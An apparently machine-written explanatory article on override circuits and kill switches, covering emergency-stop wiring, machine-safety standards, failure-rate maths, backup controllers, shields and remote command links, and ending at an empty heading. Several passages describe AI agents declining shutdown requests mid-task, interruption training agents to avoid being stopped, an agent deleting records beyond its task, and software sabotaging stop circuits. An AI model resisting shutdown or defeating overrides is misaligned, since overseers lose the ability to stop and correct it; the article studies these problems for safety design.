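# Override circuits and kill switches for autonomous AI systems

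## What an override circuit consists of

An override is a mechanism that replaces a machine's own decision with an operator's command. The operator is the person or organisation entitled to give that command. The machine may be anything that acts without approval at each step, from a train to a computer program that edits files and sends messages. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) traces overrides back to an American law of 1893, which required interstate railroads to equip their trains with continuous brakes so that the driver could control the speed. The European Union's AI Act likewise requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state".

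An override is a chain of six parts, though people usually call it a kill switch, an off-switch or a big red button, names that suggest a single part. A fault in any of the six can defeat the override.

### The six parts

An override circuit starts with a trigger, the person or automatic monitor that decides to intervene and issues a command. A link, which can be a wire, a radio channel or a computer network, carries the command to a receiver. In a careful design, the receiver checks that the sender is authorized. An actuator then enforces the command by taking away the machine's means of acting. This leaves the machine in a safe state, in which it does no further harm.

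One common type of warehouse robot has wheels and a lift for carrying shelves. A worker sees one heading for a colleague who has stepped into the aisle, and presses the button on a handheld radio unit. The worker is the trigger, though a laser scanner on the robot's bumper could also be one. The unit sends a short coded message, which is the command, over a radio channel, which is the link. A small safety controller on the robot receives the message and opens a heavy switch in the motors' power supply. This cuts the current to the wheels, and springs push the brakes shut. The switch and the brakes are the actuator. The robot stops with its wheels locked and its lift still holding the load, and stays that way until somebody resets it by hand.

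The safety controller is separate from the computer that plans the robot's route. After a stop command, that computer may keep calculating the quickest path to the packing station, but its output no longer reaches the wheels. The designer can also make the safety controller treat a lost radio signal as a stop command. Engineers call an override fail-safe when a broken wire, lost power or lost signal stops the robot.

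An override circuit can also stop an agent that is only software. Suppose a retailer uses an agent built on a language model to copy customer records from an old database to a new one, and runs it on servers rented from a cloud company. An engineer notices that the agent is deleting records it should only copy. She logs in to the cloud company's management page and gives an order to end the agent's program and cancel its credentials, the digital keys that let it into the databases. The engineer is the trigger and her order is the command. The order travels over the internet (the link) to the cloud company's management software (the receiver). The server's operating system then ends the program, and the databases stop accepting the keys. These two measures make up the actuator.

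The safe state is much harder to specify for this agent than for the robot. The agent may have started helper agents on other machines, and a half-finished change may be sitting in the database. Perez warns that stopping the agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report by more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, lists what would be needed to retire an agent safely. The operator would have to cancel the agent's credentials, end any helper agents and background jobs it had started, release the rented computing and network capacity, and keep the records that a later investigation would need. An emergency stop would require much the same steps. The report leaves the subject to future research, which suggests that there is not yet a settled safe state for software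 agents.

Good hardware does not help if nothing triggers it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts transit station in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and the steps caught his shirt. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

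### Stopping, slowing, redirecting and handing over

A full stop is sometimes the wrong command, since a car that shuts down in the fast lane of a motorway, for example, is not in a safe state. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 report, notes that after a shutdown, a critical task such as driving may have to pass to a specialised system that limits the risk. Machine-safety standards also divide plain stops into several categories, according to when the power goes off.

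An operator can instead slow the machine. This means a lower top speed for the robot and a cap on how many records the database agent may change per minute. Slowing gives people time to find out whether there is a fault, but does not remove it.

Redirecting a machine means replacing the action it chose with a different one, such as by sending a robot to an empty bay. *The Singapore Consensus* calls such procedures "override protocols", which replace a harmful system or its outputs with safe ones.

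Finally, an override can hand control to a person. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) includes this in the purpose of a kill switch, which either freezes the robot in place or lets a human operator drive it away from danger by remote control. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building software agents, has an equivalent "return of control" setting, in which the agent passes a proposed action to a person, who can change its details before it takes effect.

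These effects make different demands on whoever triggers them. Ordering a stop requires knowing only that something is wrong and that stopping is safe. Redirecting requires knowing a better course, and a handover requires a person who is awake, informed and competent to take over. The requirement for a handover is easy to underestimate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, both identify approval fatigue, in which users get used to the prompts and start approving without looking, as a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action.

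### How learning systems and language models work

The robot's brakes work the same way however sophisticated its route planner is. Other overrides depend on what happens inside the system, and understanding them requires a few concepts from machine learning.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation, to collect more reward over time. Riedl and Harrison give the example of an agent in a small simulated world. The agent earns 10 points for every time step it spends in a goal cell, which stands for a task such as stacking boxes, and loses 1 point for every step it spends anywhere else. The highest possible total in a trial of 1,000 steps is 9,967, from three steps of travel and 997 at the goal.

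Their agent learns by a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

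Suppose the current estimate is 4, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. If the action leads to a reward of 10 and a new situation worth another 10, the bracket contains 10 + 9 − 4 = 15, and the estimate rises to 11.5. If an operator instead interrupts the robot, so that it receives −1 and lands in a situation worth nothing, the bracket contains −5, and the estimate falls to 1.5. Because the formula has no term for operator intervention, the interruption lowers the estimate just as a bad result of the action would, and the policy shifts accordingly. Researchers call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not teach it to avoid or seek them.

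A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a continuation. Its weights are the numbers that define this computation, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The context is the text the model is working from at a given moment, including the operator's instructions, the user's request and whatever the model has written so far. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from the context to produce the next piece of text, so they vary with the input.

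A model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer places the model inside an ordinary program, often called a harness, which runs in a loop. The harness sends the context to the model, and the model outputs a request, for instance to open a web page or delete a file. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context for the next pass. Perez distinguishes agents from chatbots by this direct access to tools, which lets an agent take an action that a chatbot would only describe. Because the model's requests pass through conventional software, an operator can, at least in the simple case, halt that software without any input from the model.

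### Three places to install an override

An override can sit around the system, beneath its software in hardware, or inside the model.

Most existing overrides are outside the system they control, such as a robot's safety controller or a cloud company's management page. For software agents, Perez distinguishes hard and soft stops. A hard stop revokes the agent's identity and all its authorisations, while a soft stop withdraws permissions or access to tools but may leave the agent running. Both can be quick, but they only limit what the system can do and don't correct whatever made it choose badly.

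An override can also be built into the chips that run the software. *The Singapore Consensus* describes hardware mechanisms that would block or halt a computing job if it failed an authentication check. These mechanisms are attractive because the check would apply to any software the chip ran. According to the report, the main barrier to using them is the engineering work of building them and fitting them into existing equipment.

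A developer can intervene inside the model by changing its weights through further training, changing the standing instructions in its context, or altering its activations while it runs (activation steering). Unlike cutting the power, such an intervention can in principle change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. It requires access to the model's internals and some confidence that the change has only the intended effect.

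Other authors draw these boundaries differently. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which tests kill switches for AI agents, distinguishes internal switches from external ones. An internal switch modifies the agent itself, including its weights, its instructions or the software that runs the model. An external switch acts only through the agent's surroundings, such as the web pages it reads. The external switches in that study consist of text, and they work only if the model reads the text and then stops. The term "external" causes confusion because it suggests something like the robot's power switch.

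### Does the system have to cooperate?

The worry behind override circuits is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Can digital computers think?*, a radio talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turning off the power requires nothing from the machine, but Turing mentioned it only as a passing concession in an argument about human pride and did not go on to ask whether it would work.

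The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people need feedback about what a machine is doing before they can correct it. When a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator of such a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. He also gave the example of a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier.

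Wiener's problem lies in the trigger, so a better actuator does not solve it, and it has become more pressing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about current agents, which can act at superhuman speed and scale and sometimes take irreversible steps. An automatic monitor can keep up with a fast machine, but only for the kinds of harm its designers thought to look for.

Wiener also saw a problem unrelated to speed. People want a machine to be intelligent, so that it can help them, and also subservient, but he thought it could not be completely both. The most important question in judging any override is therefore whether it needs the system's cooperation or works regardless of what the system decides.

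Unlike the robot's power switch, a stop request placed in a language model's context depends heavily on the model's cooperation, because the model itself is the receiver and much of the actuator. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a test of this arrangement, in which the experimenters insert a shutdown request into an agent's context in the middle of a task and record the response. Agents that did not comply gave reasons that included the priority of the task and doubts about the request's authority. Such doubts can be reasonable, because an attacker can plant a false instruction in material that an agent reads, which is called prompt injection, and an agent that obeyed every message telling it to stop would be easy to sabotage. Some researchers therefore work on corrigibility, a system's tolerance of being corrected, altered or shut down by its operators. Others, including Perez, would rely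 more on external layers that work without the agent's cooperation.

The second approach seems the safer foundation, but an override is independent of the system only as long as the system cannot interfere with the trigger, the link or the receiver. Cooperation is still useful when it is available. The retailer's engineer might first ask the agent to finish writing the current record and shut down, then cancel its credentials a minute later whether or not it has done so.

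## Emergency stops and backup controllers

The emergency stop on factory machinery is the most familiar override that needs no cooperation from the machine. It relies on the machine being harmless without power, which is usually the case. A walking robot or an aircraft can be dangerous without power, so its designer needs a simple, verified backup controller that takes over when the main one leaves safe limits.

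### The wiring of an emergency stop

A small current, typically at 24 volts, runs through the contacts of a machine's red emergency stop button to a relay, a switch that supplies power to the motors while an electromagnet holds it closed. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart and stops the current, and a spring then opens the relay, cutting power to the motors. Engineers call this a normally closed loop. A long conveyor can have a dozen buttons in the same loop, and pressing any one of them breaks it.

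The closed emergency-stop loop is fail-safe because the machine stops if a forklift severs the cable, a terminal comes loose or the power supply dies. If the button instead completed a circuit when pressed, the machine would run normally with its cable cut, and nobody would find out until the button did nothing in an emergency. The drawback of the closed loop is that every loose terminal halts production.

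Some faults can still stop a single loop from cutting the power. A heavy current can weld the relay's contacts together so that the spring cannot separate them, and a crushed cable can press two wires together so that the current bypasses the button. Designers therefore build two channels. The button has two sets of contacts, each with its own wires, and the channels operate two heavy-duty relays, called contactors, placed one after the other in the motor's supply so that either can cut the power alone.

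A safety relay, a small unit between the button and the contactors, compares the two channels. If one opens while the other stays closed, the relay opens both contactors and blocks a restart until someone finds the fault. It also receives a signal from an auxiliary contact in each contactor, rigidly linked to the main contacts, so it can detect a contactor that has welded shut. Without these checks, one channel could stay broken for years without the owner knowing.

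An emergency stop button latches when someone presses it. To restart the machine, a person has to release the button by hand and then, on most machines, press a separate reset button. The second step protects a worker whose arm is still inside the machine when a colleague releases the emergency stop.

Unlike a hardwired circuit, a program can freeze while its outputs keep their last values, which may leave a motor running. A watchdog timer guards against this by working like a dead-man's switch for the program. It is a counter on separate hardware that runs down and opens the stop circuit unless the program keeps restarting it. If the program completes its control loop every 10 milliseconds and the watchdog allows 50, the motors lose power within 50 milliseconds of a freeze.

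A watchdog timer shows only that the program is still running. A program that computes the wrong speed on time will keep restarting the timer. Careful designers let the program restart it only after passing some internal checks, such as whether two sensors agree, but this catches only the errors those checks cover.

### The priority rule and the stop categories

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the requirements for the emergency stop in ISO 13850. The latest published edition is the third, *Safety of machinery* (2015), and ISO opened a periodic review of it in October 2025.

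The priority rule requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode of the machine. For example, neither a maintenance mode nor an unfinished job can suspend it. Once triggered, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it. No start command can take effect before the reset, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

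The one limit on this priority is that the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. A press that has closed on someone's hand may need power to open again, so cutting the power could keep the hand trapped. ISO also notes that magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place, may have to stay on during a stop. If one switched off while the workpiece was still spinning, the machine would throw it.

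Another clause requires a design that lets someone press the emergency stop without first considering the consequences. The designer must consider them in advance, because a bystander who has to work out whether a sudden halt could hurt someone else will hesitate. ISO lets manufacturers use the emergency stop to complement guards and other safeguards, but not to replace them.

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, covers how the power is shut off. Its sixth edition, IEC (2016), revised the requirements on emergency stops and on "safe torque off", in which the electronics that feed a motor stay connected to the mains but can no longer make the motor turn. An amendment followed in 2021, and IEC (2026), the standard for emergency stop buttons, refers to the amended version. European countries adopted the amendment later.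 EVS's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the Estonian edition of the European version, has included it since June 2025.

IEC 60204-1 divides stops into three categories:

| Category | What happens to the power | Example | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | A conveyor with spring-loaded brakes | Yes |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then lose power once it stands still | A heavy centrifuge | Yes |
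| 2 | The motors brake the machine and keep their power | A robot arm holding its position between tasks | No |

Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, but it can be slow. A centrifuge drum without brakes may spin for minutes after its motor loses power. Category 1 uses the motor to work against the rotation, which could stop the drum in seconds but depends on the motor's electronics during that time. Designers commonly add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the drum has stopped. Category 2 cannot be used for emergency stops because it leaves the motors powered, so a faulty controller could still run them.

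### How often a stop circuit fails

A stop circuit may go unused for months, so its important property is the probability that it will fail when someone needs it. Engineers estimate this probability of failure on demand from the rate of dangerous faults that the circuit's own diagnostics do not detect.

Take a single channel in which such faults arise at a rate λ of one in a million per hour, or about one in 114 years of continuous running. A technician tests the channel once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours. A hidden fault stays hidden until the next test. Just after a test the probability that the channel is dead is close to zero, and it climbs to about λT just before the next one. The average over the year is half of that:

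λT / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

The channel would therefore fail about once in 230 demands.

With two independent channels, both have to be dead at the same moment. The probability of this at time t after the test is (λt)², and its average over the year is (λT)²/3, or about 0.000026, which is one failure in 39,000 demands.

Real channels are not independent, however. The same flood can reach both, or the same overheated cabinet, or the same technician who wires them wrongly. Engineers call these common-cause failures and write β for their share of all dangerous faults. With β at 5%, the sum becomes:

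((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2 ≈ 0.000023 + 0.000219 ≈ 0.00024

The two-channel circuit fails about once in 4,100 demands, which makes it 18 times as reliable as a single channel. It would be about 170 times as reliable if the channels failed independently. Common-cause failures, which disable both channels together, account for nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

A third channel therefore adds little protection. If β stays at 5%, it lowers the figure only from 0.00024 to 0.00022, because the flood that reaches two channels also reaches the third. Testing the two channels monthly would lower it to about 0.00002. Separate cable routes and parts from different manufacturers also help, because they reduce β.

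These calculations assume that faults are random. The rate λ comes from data on large numbers of similar parts, which wear out at times unrelated to when they are needed. A design error, however, is present in every copy from the first day, and yearly tests will keep missing it unless they reproduce the conditions that trigger it.

These calculations do not account for sabotage, whether by a person or by software with access to the circuit. A saboteur chooses when to disable the stop and is likely to disable both channels together. The failure rate λ and the common-cause fraction β then have no meaningful values, and a yearly average does not apply because the failure is timed to coincide with the emergency. A figure of 0.00024 is good evidence about worn contacts but not about sabotage. It helps to separate the stop circuit from the computer that plans the machine's actions, so that the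 computer has no wire or software path through which it could alter the circuit.

Some newer designs deliberately give up part of that separation. Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoid robots that interprets sensor data and stops the robot only when conditions are unsafe. Amit Goel, who works on robotics at Nvidia, said the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often (*The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Wall Street Journal report in Mint, July 2026). This communication should reduce needless stops, but it also creates more routes by which one fault could reach both systems, so the manufacturer would have to show that β is still small.

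### When cutting the power is dangerous

A quadcopter drone whose motors stop at a height of 50 metres hits the ground about three seconds later at roughly 110 kilometres an hour. A car that loses power on a motorway may also lose its power steering. An automated car needs something to keep steering it until it reaches what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", which could be a stop on the hard shoulder.

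Even a machine that is stable without power can be stopped at a dangerous point. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) notes that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. For example, a robot arm might halt while pouring molten metal. He recommends that engineers define an approved way to end each action early, then test it by withdrawing the robot's authorisation at random points and checking whether the robot follows the plan. He also distinguishes withdrawn authorisation from a fault or a hazard, because a robot can lose permission for an action that is still physically safe. In that case, the robot usually has time to put its load down before stopping.

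Walking robots have made the danger of cutting a robot's power an urgent problem for standards bodies. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance, and some models now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told the Journal that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Makers of humanoids said they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by one, but the machines have only begun to enter workplaces. At one car-parts factory, robots made by Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage.

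An ordinary emergency stop is poorly suited to a robot that balances actively. ISO 13850 requires that a stop create no additional hazards, and it exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce. A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, arguably breaks this requirement when a humanoid is beside a worker, because the robot could fall. Other standards also have gaps. According to a proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around.

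The new standard will be ISO 25785-1. According to ISO's published summary, *Robotics*, it covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It excludes road vehicles, aircraft, and robots in homes or other places open to the public. By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, at which national standards bodies comment on it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade association, said in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* in February 2026 that work had officially begun in May 2025, with more than 120 experts from 17 countries taking part and publication planned for about May 2028. Until then, factories have no finished international standard written for humanoids working next to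 people.

Meanwhile, manufacturers have developed their own solutions. The German company Neura Robotics makes a 176-pound (80-kilogram) two-legged robot that first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If it cannot recover, it will fold down onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition, according to the company's founder, David Reger. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, avoids the balance problem by mounting long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. The low centre of mass keeps the robot upright without power, so an ordinary emergency stop works.

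A legged robot could use a category 1 stop, in which it kneels or sits down before the power goes off. But the robot has to balance as it does this, and if the main controller handles the movement, the stop depends on the component that may have caused the emergency. An independent stop needs a second controller that can lower the robot to the floor.

### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a general design for such a second controller, called Simplex. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* presents the idea. A Simplex system has a main controller, which may be complicated, experimental or learned from data, and a backup controller that performs worse but is simple enough for engineers to verify. Both run side by side, and a switching rule determines which one commands the machine at any moment. Aerospace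 engineers use the broader term runtime assurance for methods that constrain an unverified system while it operates.

The switching rule must hand control to the backup controller before the machine becomes unsafe. If a robot with weak brakes is half a metre from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres a second, no controller can prevent a collision. The rule therefore depends on the recoverable region, the set of all conditions from which the backup controller can still keep the machine safe. The main controller may carry on as long as the machine will remain inside that region until the next check, whatever the main controller does in the meantime. Otherwise the backup takes over.

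For the warehouse robot the backup controller can be nothing more than full braking. Suppose the robot travels at a speed v of 2 metres a second. Its brakes slow it by a = 1 metre per second each second, and a delay t of 0.2 seconds passes between the check and the first braking. The distance it needs is:

v × t + v² / (2a) = 2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 metres

At this speed, the recoverable region begins 2.0 metres from the obstacle. Because of the delay, the override has to trigger 0.4 metres earlier, at 2.4 metres. The route planner is unrestricted until that point, when the brakes take over even if the planner was about to turn away.

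This result assumes that 2 metres a second is the robot's top speed. If the main controller could still accelerate by 1 metre per second each second during the delay, the robot would be moving at 2.2 metres a second when braking began, and it would need 2.84 metres to stop. On an oily floor that halved the braking, a robot limited to 2 metres a second would need 4.4 metres. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second, the person covers another 3.3 metres in the 2.2 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the override has to begin when they are 5.7 metres apart. The verified part of a Simplex system is therefore reliable only if its assumptions about floors, sensors and people are correct.

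A more cautious rule can make the robot less useful. With the 5.7-metre rule, the robot would brake constantly in a busy aisle, and its owner would be tempted to switch the protection off. A better backup controller reduces this problem. Brakes twice as strong, for example, would cut the basic distance from 2.4 metres to 1.4, giving the main controller an extra metre to work in. The designer also has to decide when to return control to the main controller. If that happened at the same 2.4 metres, the robot could jerk back and forth between the two controllers, so designers usually require a wider margin before handing control back.

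The main attraction of a backup controller for AI is that nobody has to understand the main controller. However, this design is also vulnerable to common-cause failure, because the two controllers can share a weakness. If both rely on one distance sensor and it reads three metres when the wall is two metres away, the switching rule lets the robot drive on.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

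The best-documented backup controller in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), overrides a human pilot. It has flown in the US Air Force's F-16 fighters since 2014 and is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after becoming disoriented or losing consciousness under high acceleration. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

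In Simplex terms, the pilot is the main controller. The system continuously compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The backup controller performs only this manoeuvre. The pilot doesn't have to act, but can override the system.

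The manoeuvre needs height just as the robot needs braking distance. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres a second loses a little under 300 metres while it levels out at a steady 5 g, and about another 140 metres for each second spent rolling upright first. The system has to start the manoeuvre while that much height remains, but preferably not much earlier. Air Combat Command, which supplies the Air Force's fighter units, requires the system to activate only when a ground collision would otherwise follow. Fighter pilots have to fly low as part of their job, and they would be unlikely to tolerate a system that kept interrupting them.

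In one case, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved a trainee pilot from an allied country who had lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes how the pilot later met the test squadron that had proved the system. No other override would probably have worked, because the pilot could neither notice the danger nor respond to a warning.

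The developers' counts of aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, repeated the company's numbers as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would receive the system. Much of Lockheed Martin's page dates from about 2019, so its count may be out of date and the true total may be higher.

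Before Auto GCAS entered service, DefenceTalk reported an Air Force projection that it would save 14 aircraft, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. The system has already saved more pilots than projected. The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but this is an estimate of its capability. The counts of saves show that the system works in real emergencies, but they don't show how often it fails, because there are no matching figures for crashes it missed or pull-ups it made needlessly.

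Buyers seem convinced by the system. The laboratory says it was extended to the newer F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Much of this success is due to the problem itself. The ground doesn't move and is well mapped, an aircraft is unsafe when its predicted path meets the terrain, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

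### Shields for learned policies

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, so it will try dangerous actions unless something prevents it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, 2018) proposes a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions both during and after training. The shield either gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one.

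To build a shield, engineers write the safety requirement in a formal logic and make a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. An algorithm marks every situation in the model that violates the requirement. It then marks every situation in which each available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until there is nothing new to mark. The unmarked situations are the ones from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent among them. The unmarked set serves the same purpose as the recoverable region in Simplex.

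Suppose the warehouse robot must never run out of battery away from its charger, and each step, including waiting, uses one unit of charge. The unmarked situations are those with at least as many units of charge as steps to the charger. If the robot is 10 steps away with 12 units left, it may move one step further away, which would leave 11 units for 11 steps. If it is 10 steps away with 11 units, it may wait but not move away. With 10 units at that distance, the shield permits only a step towards the charger, however much reward the learned policy predicts from another delivery.

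Like the braking rule, the shield works even if no one understands the policy. An agent can explore freely within the permitted actions, and if the model is right, its battery will never run flat in training. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the battery would have to run flat, perhaps many times, before the agent learned from the penalty to avoid it. When the shield substitutes an action, the designers must decide whether the learning formula credits the result to the action the agent chose or to the one the robot performed, which affects what the agent learns.

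The guarantee applies to the real robot only to the extent that the model is accurate. If an ageing battery sometimes uses two units in a step, the shield will let the robot travel too far. The model must also be small enough for the algorithm to work through. A robot with 20 relevant quantities, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ possible situations, too many to check one at a time. Engineers can group similar situations or look only a few steps ahead, but this makes the shield coarser or the guarantee weaker.

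### Harms without a formula

An engineer can measure braking distance, height above ground or battery charge and put it into a rule, but often cannot do the same for the harms that people fear from a software agent. For example, the retailer's agent was supposed to copy customer records but began to delete them. Some deletions are legitimate, such as removing duplicates, while others destroy records the company still needs. No general test would let a program check, before each deletion, whether the company still needs the record.

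An emergency stop can partly cope with this because it needs no definition of harm, so an engineer who sees something wrong can act on her own judgement. But she has to be watching, and the agent may do its damage faster than she can follow, as Wiener objected in 1960. Stopping the agent also doesn't restore lost records.

Without a measurable boundary, a Simplex system has no defined recoverable region and therefore no rule for when to switch to the backup controller. It may also be unclear what the backup controller should do. Full braking is sensible for nearly any vehicle about to hit something, but an agent halfway through negotiating a contract has no comparable action. If the agent stops replying, this might be harmless or might lose the contract.

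A shield enforces whatever requirement its designers wrote down. If they write "never delete a customer record", the agent cannot remove duplicates. A limit of 100 deletions a minute is easy to enforce and gives people time to notice a fault, but an agent that stays within it can still delete 48,000 records in eight hours. Designers could train a second neural network to judge whether each action is harmful and let it operate the switch. This may well be useful, but the switching rule would then be a learned component with an error rate, and the system would lose the verification that distinguishes Simplex and shielding.

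Sometimes designers can change the task so that a formula exists. If the database keeps every deleted record for 30 days, "recoverable" again has a precise meaning, and a simple rule can block any command that would destroy the stored copies. The engineer then has 30 days, instead of a few seconds, to notice a mistake. This method works for files and for purchases that the seller will cancel, but not for an email that a customer has already read.

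## Remote command links

Factory stop circuits and backup controllers sit inside the machine or a few metres from it. The operator of a driverless taxi or a rocket may be hundreds of kilometres away, so commands have to travel by radio or over the internet. They may arrive late or not at all, and an unauthorized person may be able to send them.

### Delay

Suppose a remote driver is watching video from a car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), and the video reaches her 0.15 seconds late. She sees a child step into the road and takes a second to react, and her brake command takes another 0.05 seconds to reach the car. The car travels 24 metres in those 1.2 seconds. If it then slows by 5 metres per second each second, it needs another 40 metres to stop. The network delay adds only 4 of the 64 metres, but that may decide whether the car hits the child.

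The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), the German transport ministry's regulation on remotely driven vehicles, defines *Fahrtverzug* as the distance a vehicle covers without control because of the delay in transmitting data. Distance is a better measure of the danger than time, because during a delay of 0.2 seconds a vehicle travels 4 metres at 72 kilometres an hour but about 30 centimetres at walking pace. The rules took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial and limit remotely driven vehicles to 80 kilometres an hour, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Germany*.

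Delay also varies from moment to moment, which engineers call jitter. A driver can learn to compensate for a constant delay by steering slightly early, but not for one that jumps without warning from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Delay affects steering more than stopping, because a stop command that arrives half a second late is usually still the right command, while a late steering correction may push the car out of its lane. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) predicts that latency will remain a bottleneck for the foreseeable future, so it proposes an interface in which the remote operator gives commands and the vehicle's own software does the steering.

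### Stop commands and dead-man's switches

When a machine stops receiving signals over its command link, it cannot detect whether the operator has sent nothing or has sent a stop command that was lost, so the designer has to decide in advance what the machine will do in that case.

In the simplest design, the machine keeps going until a stop command arrives. Sending the command several times protects against random losses. If the command is sent five times, a link that loses one message in ten at random will lose every copy only once in 100,000 attempts. But a tunnel can block all five copies to a car, just as one flood can disable both channels of a stop circuit. The operator could tell from the missing acknowledgement that something was wrong, but the car would keep going.

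A dead-man's switch stops a machine when input from its operator ceases. The name comes from the pedal or lever that a train driver has to keep pressed; if the driver collapses, the train brakes. In the remote version, the operator keeps sending permissions, each valid for a fixed period, and the machine stops when the latest one runs out. The operator can therefore stop the machine by withholding the next permission. A broken link cannot prevent this, because it also keeps new permissions from arriving.

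The drawback lies in the permission period, P. If the operator decides to stop the machine just after granting a permission, she has to wait for the whole of P. If the link fails just after a permission arrives, the machine keeps working for the whole of P, and a shorter outage does not interrupt it. Therefore:

longest wait for a stop = longest outage survived = P

Shortening the permission period P makes the machine stop sooner when the link fails, but it also causes more needless stops. Real systems perform slightly worse than the formula. With a permission period of one minute and a renewal every 10 seconds, an outage that starts just before a renewal leaves the machine only 50 seconds before its permission expires. The machine then needs more time to reach its safe state.

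With a renewal period of one minute, a warehouse robot moving at 2 metres a second could travel 120 metres after its operator decided to stop it. A 61-second network fault would halt every robot in the building. A period of one day would let a retailer's database agent work through an overnight outage, but the agent could also continue for 24 hours after an engineer withdrew her permission, long enough to delete 144,000 records even with a limit of 100 deletions a minute.

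Combining the designs is usually better. A direct stop command ordinarily halts the machine within a second, and the expiring permission stops it if the command does not get through. The designer can then choose P by weighing how much harm the machine could do while nobody can reach it against how often the link fails for longer than P. AI chips that stop computing when a licence expires involve the same trade-off. In every version, the timer has to run on a clock that the controlled software cannot change.

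### Losing contact on the road

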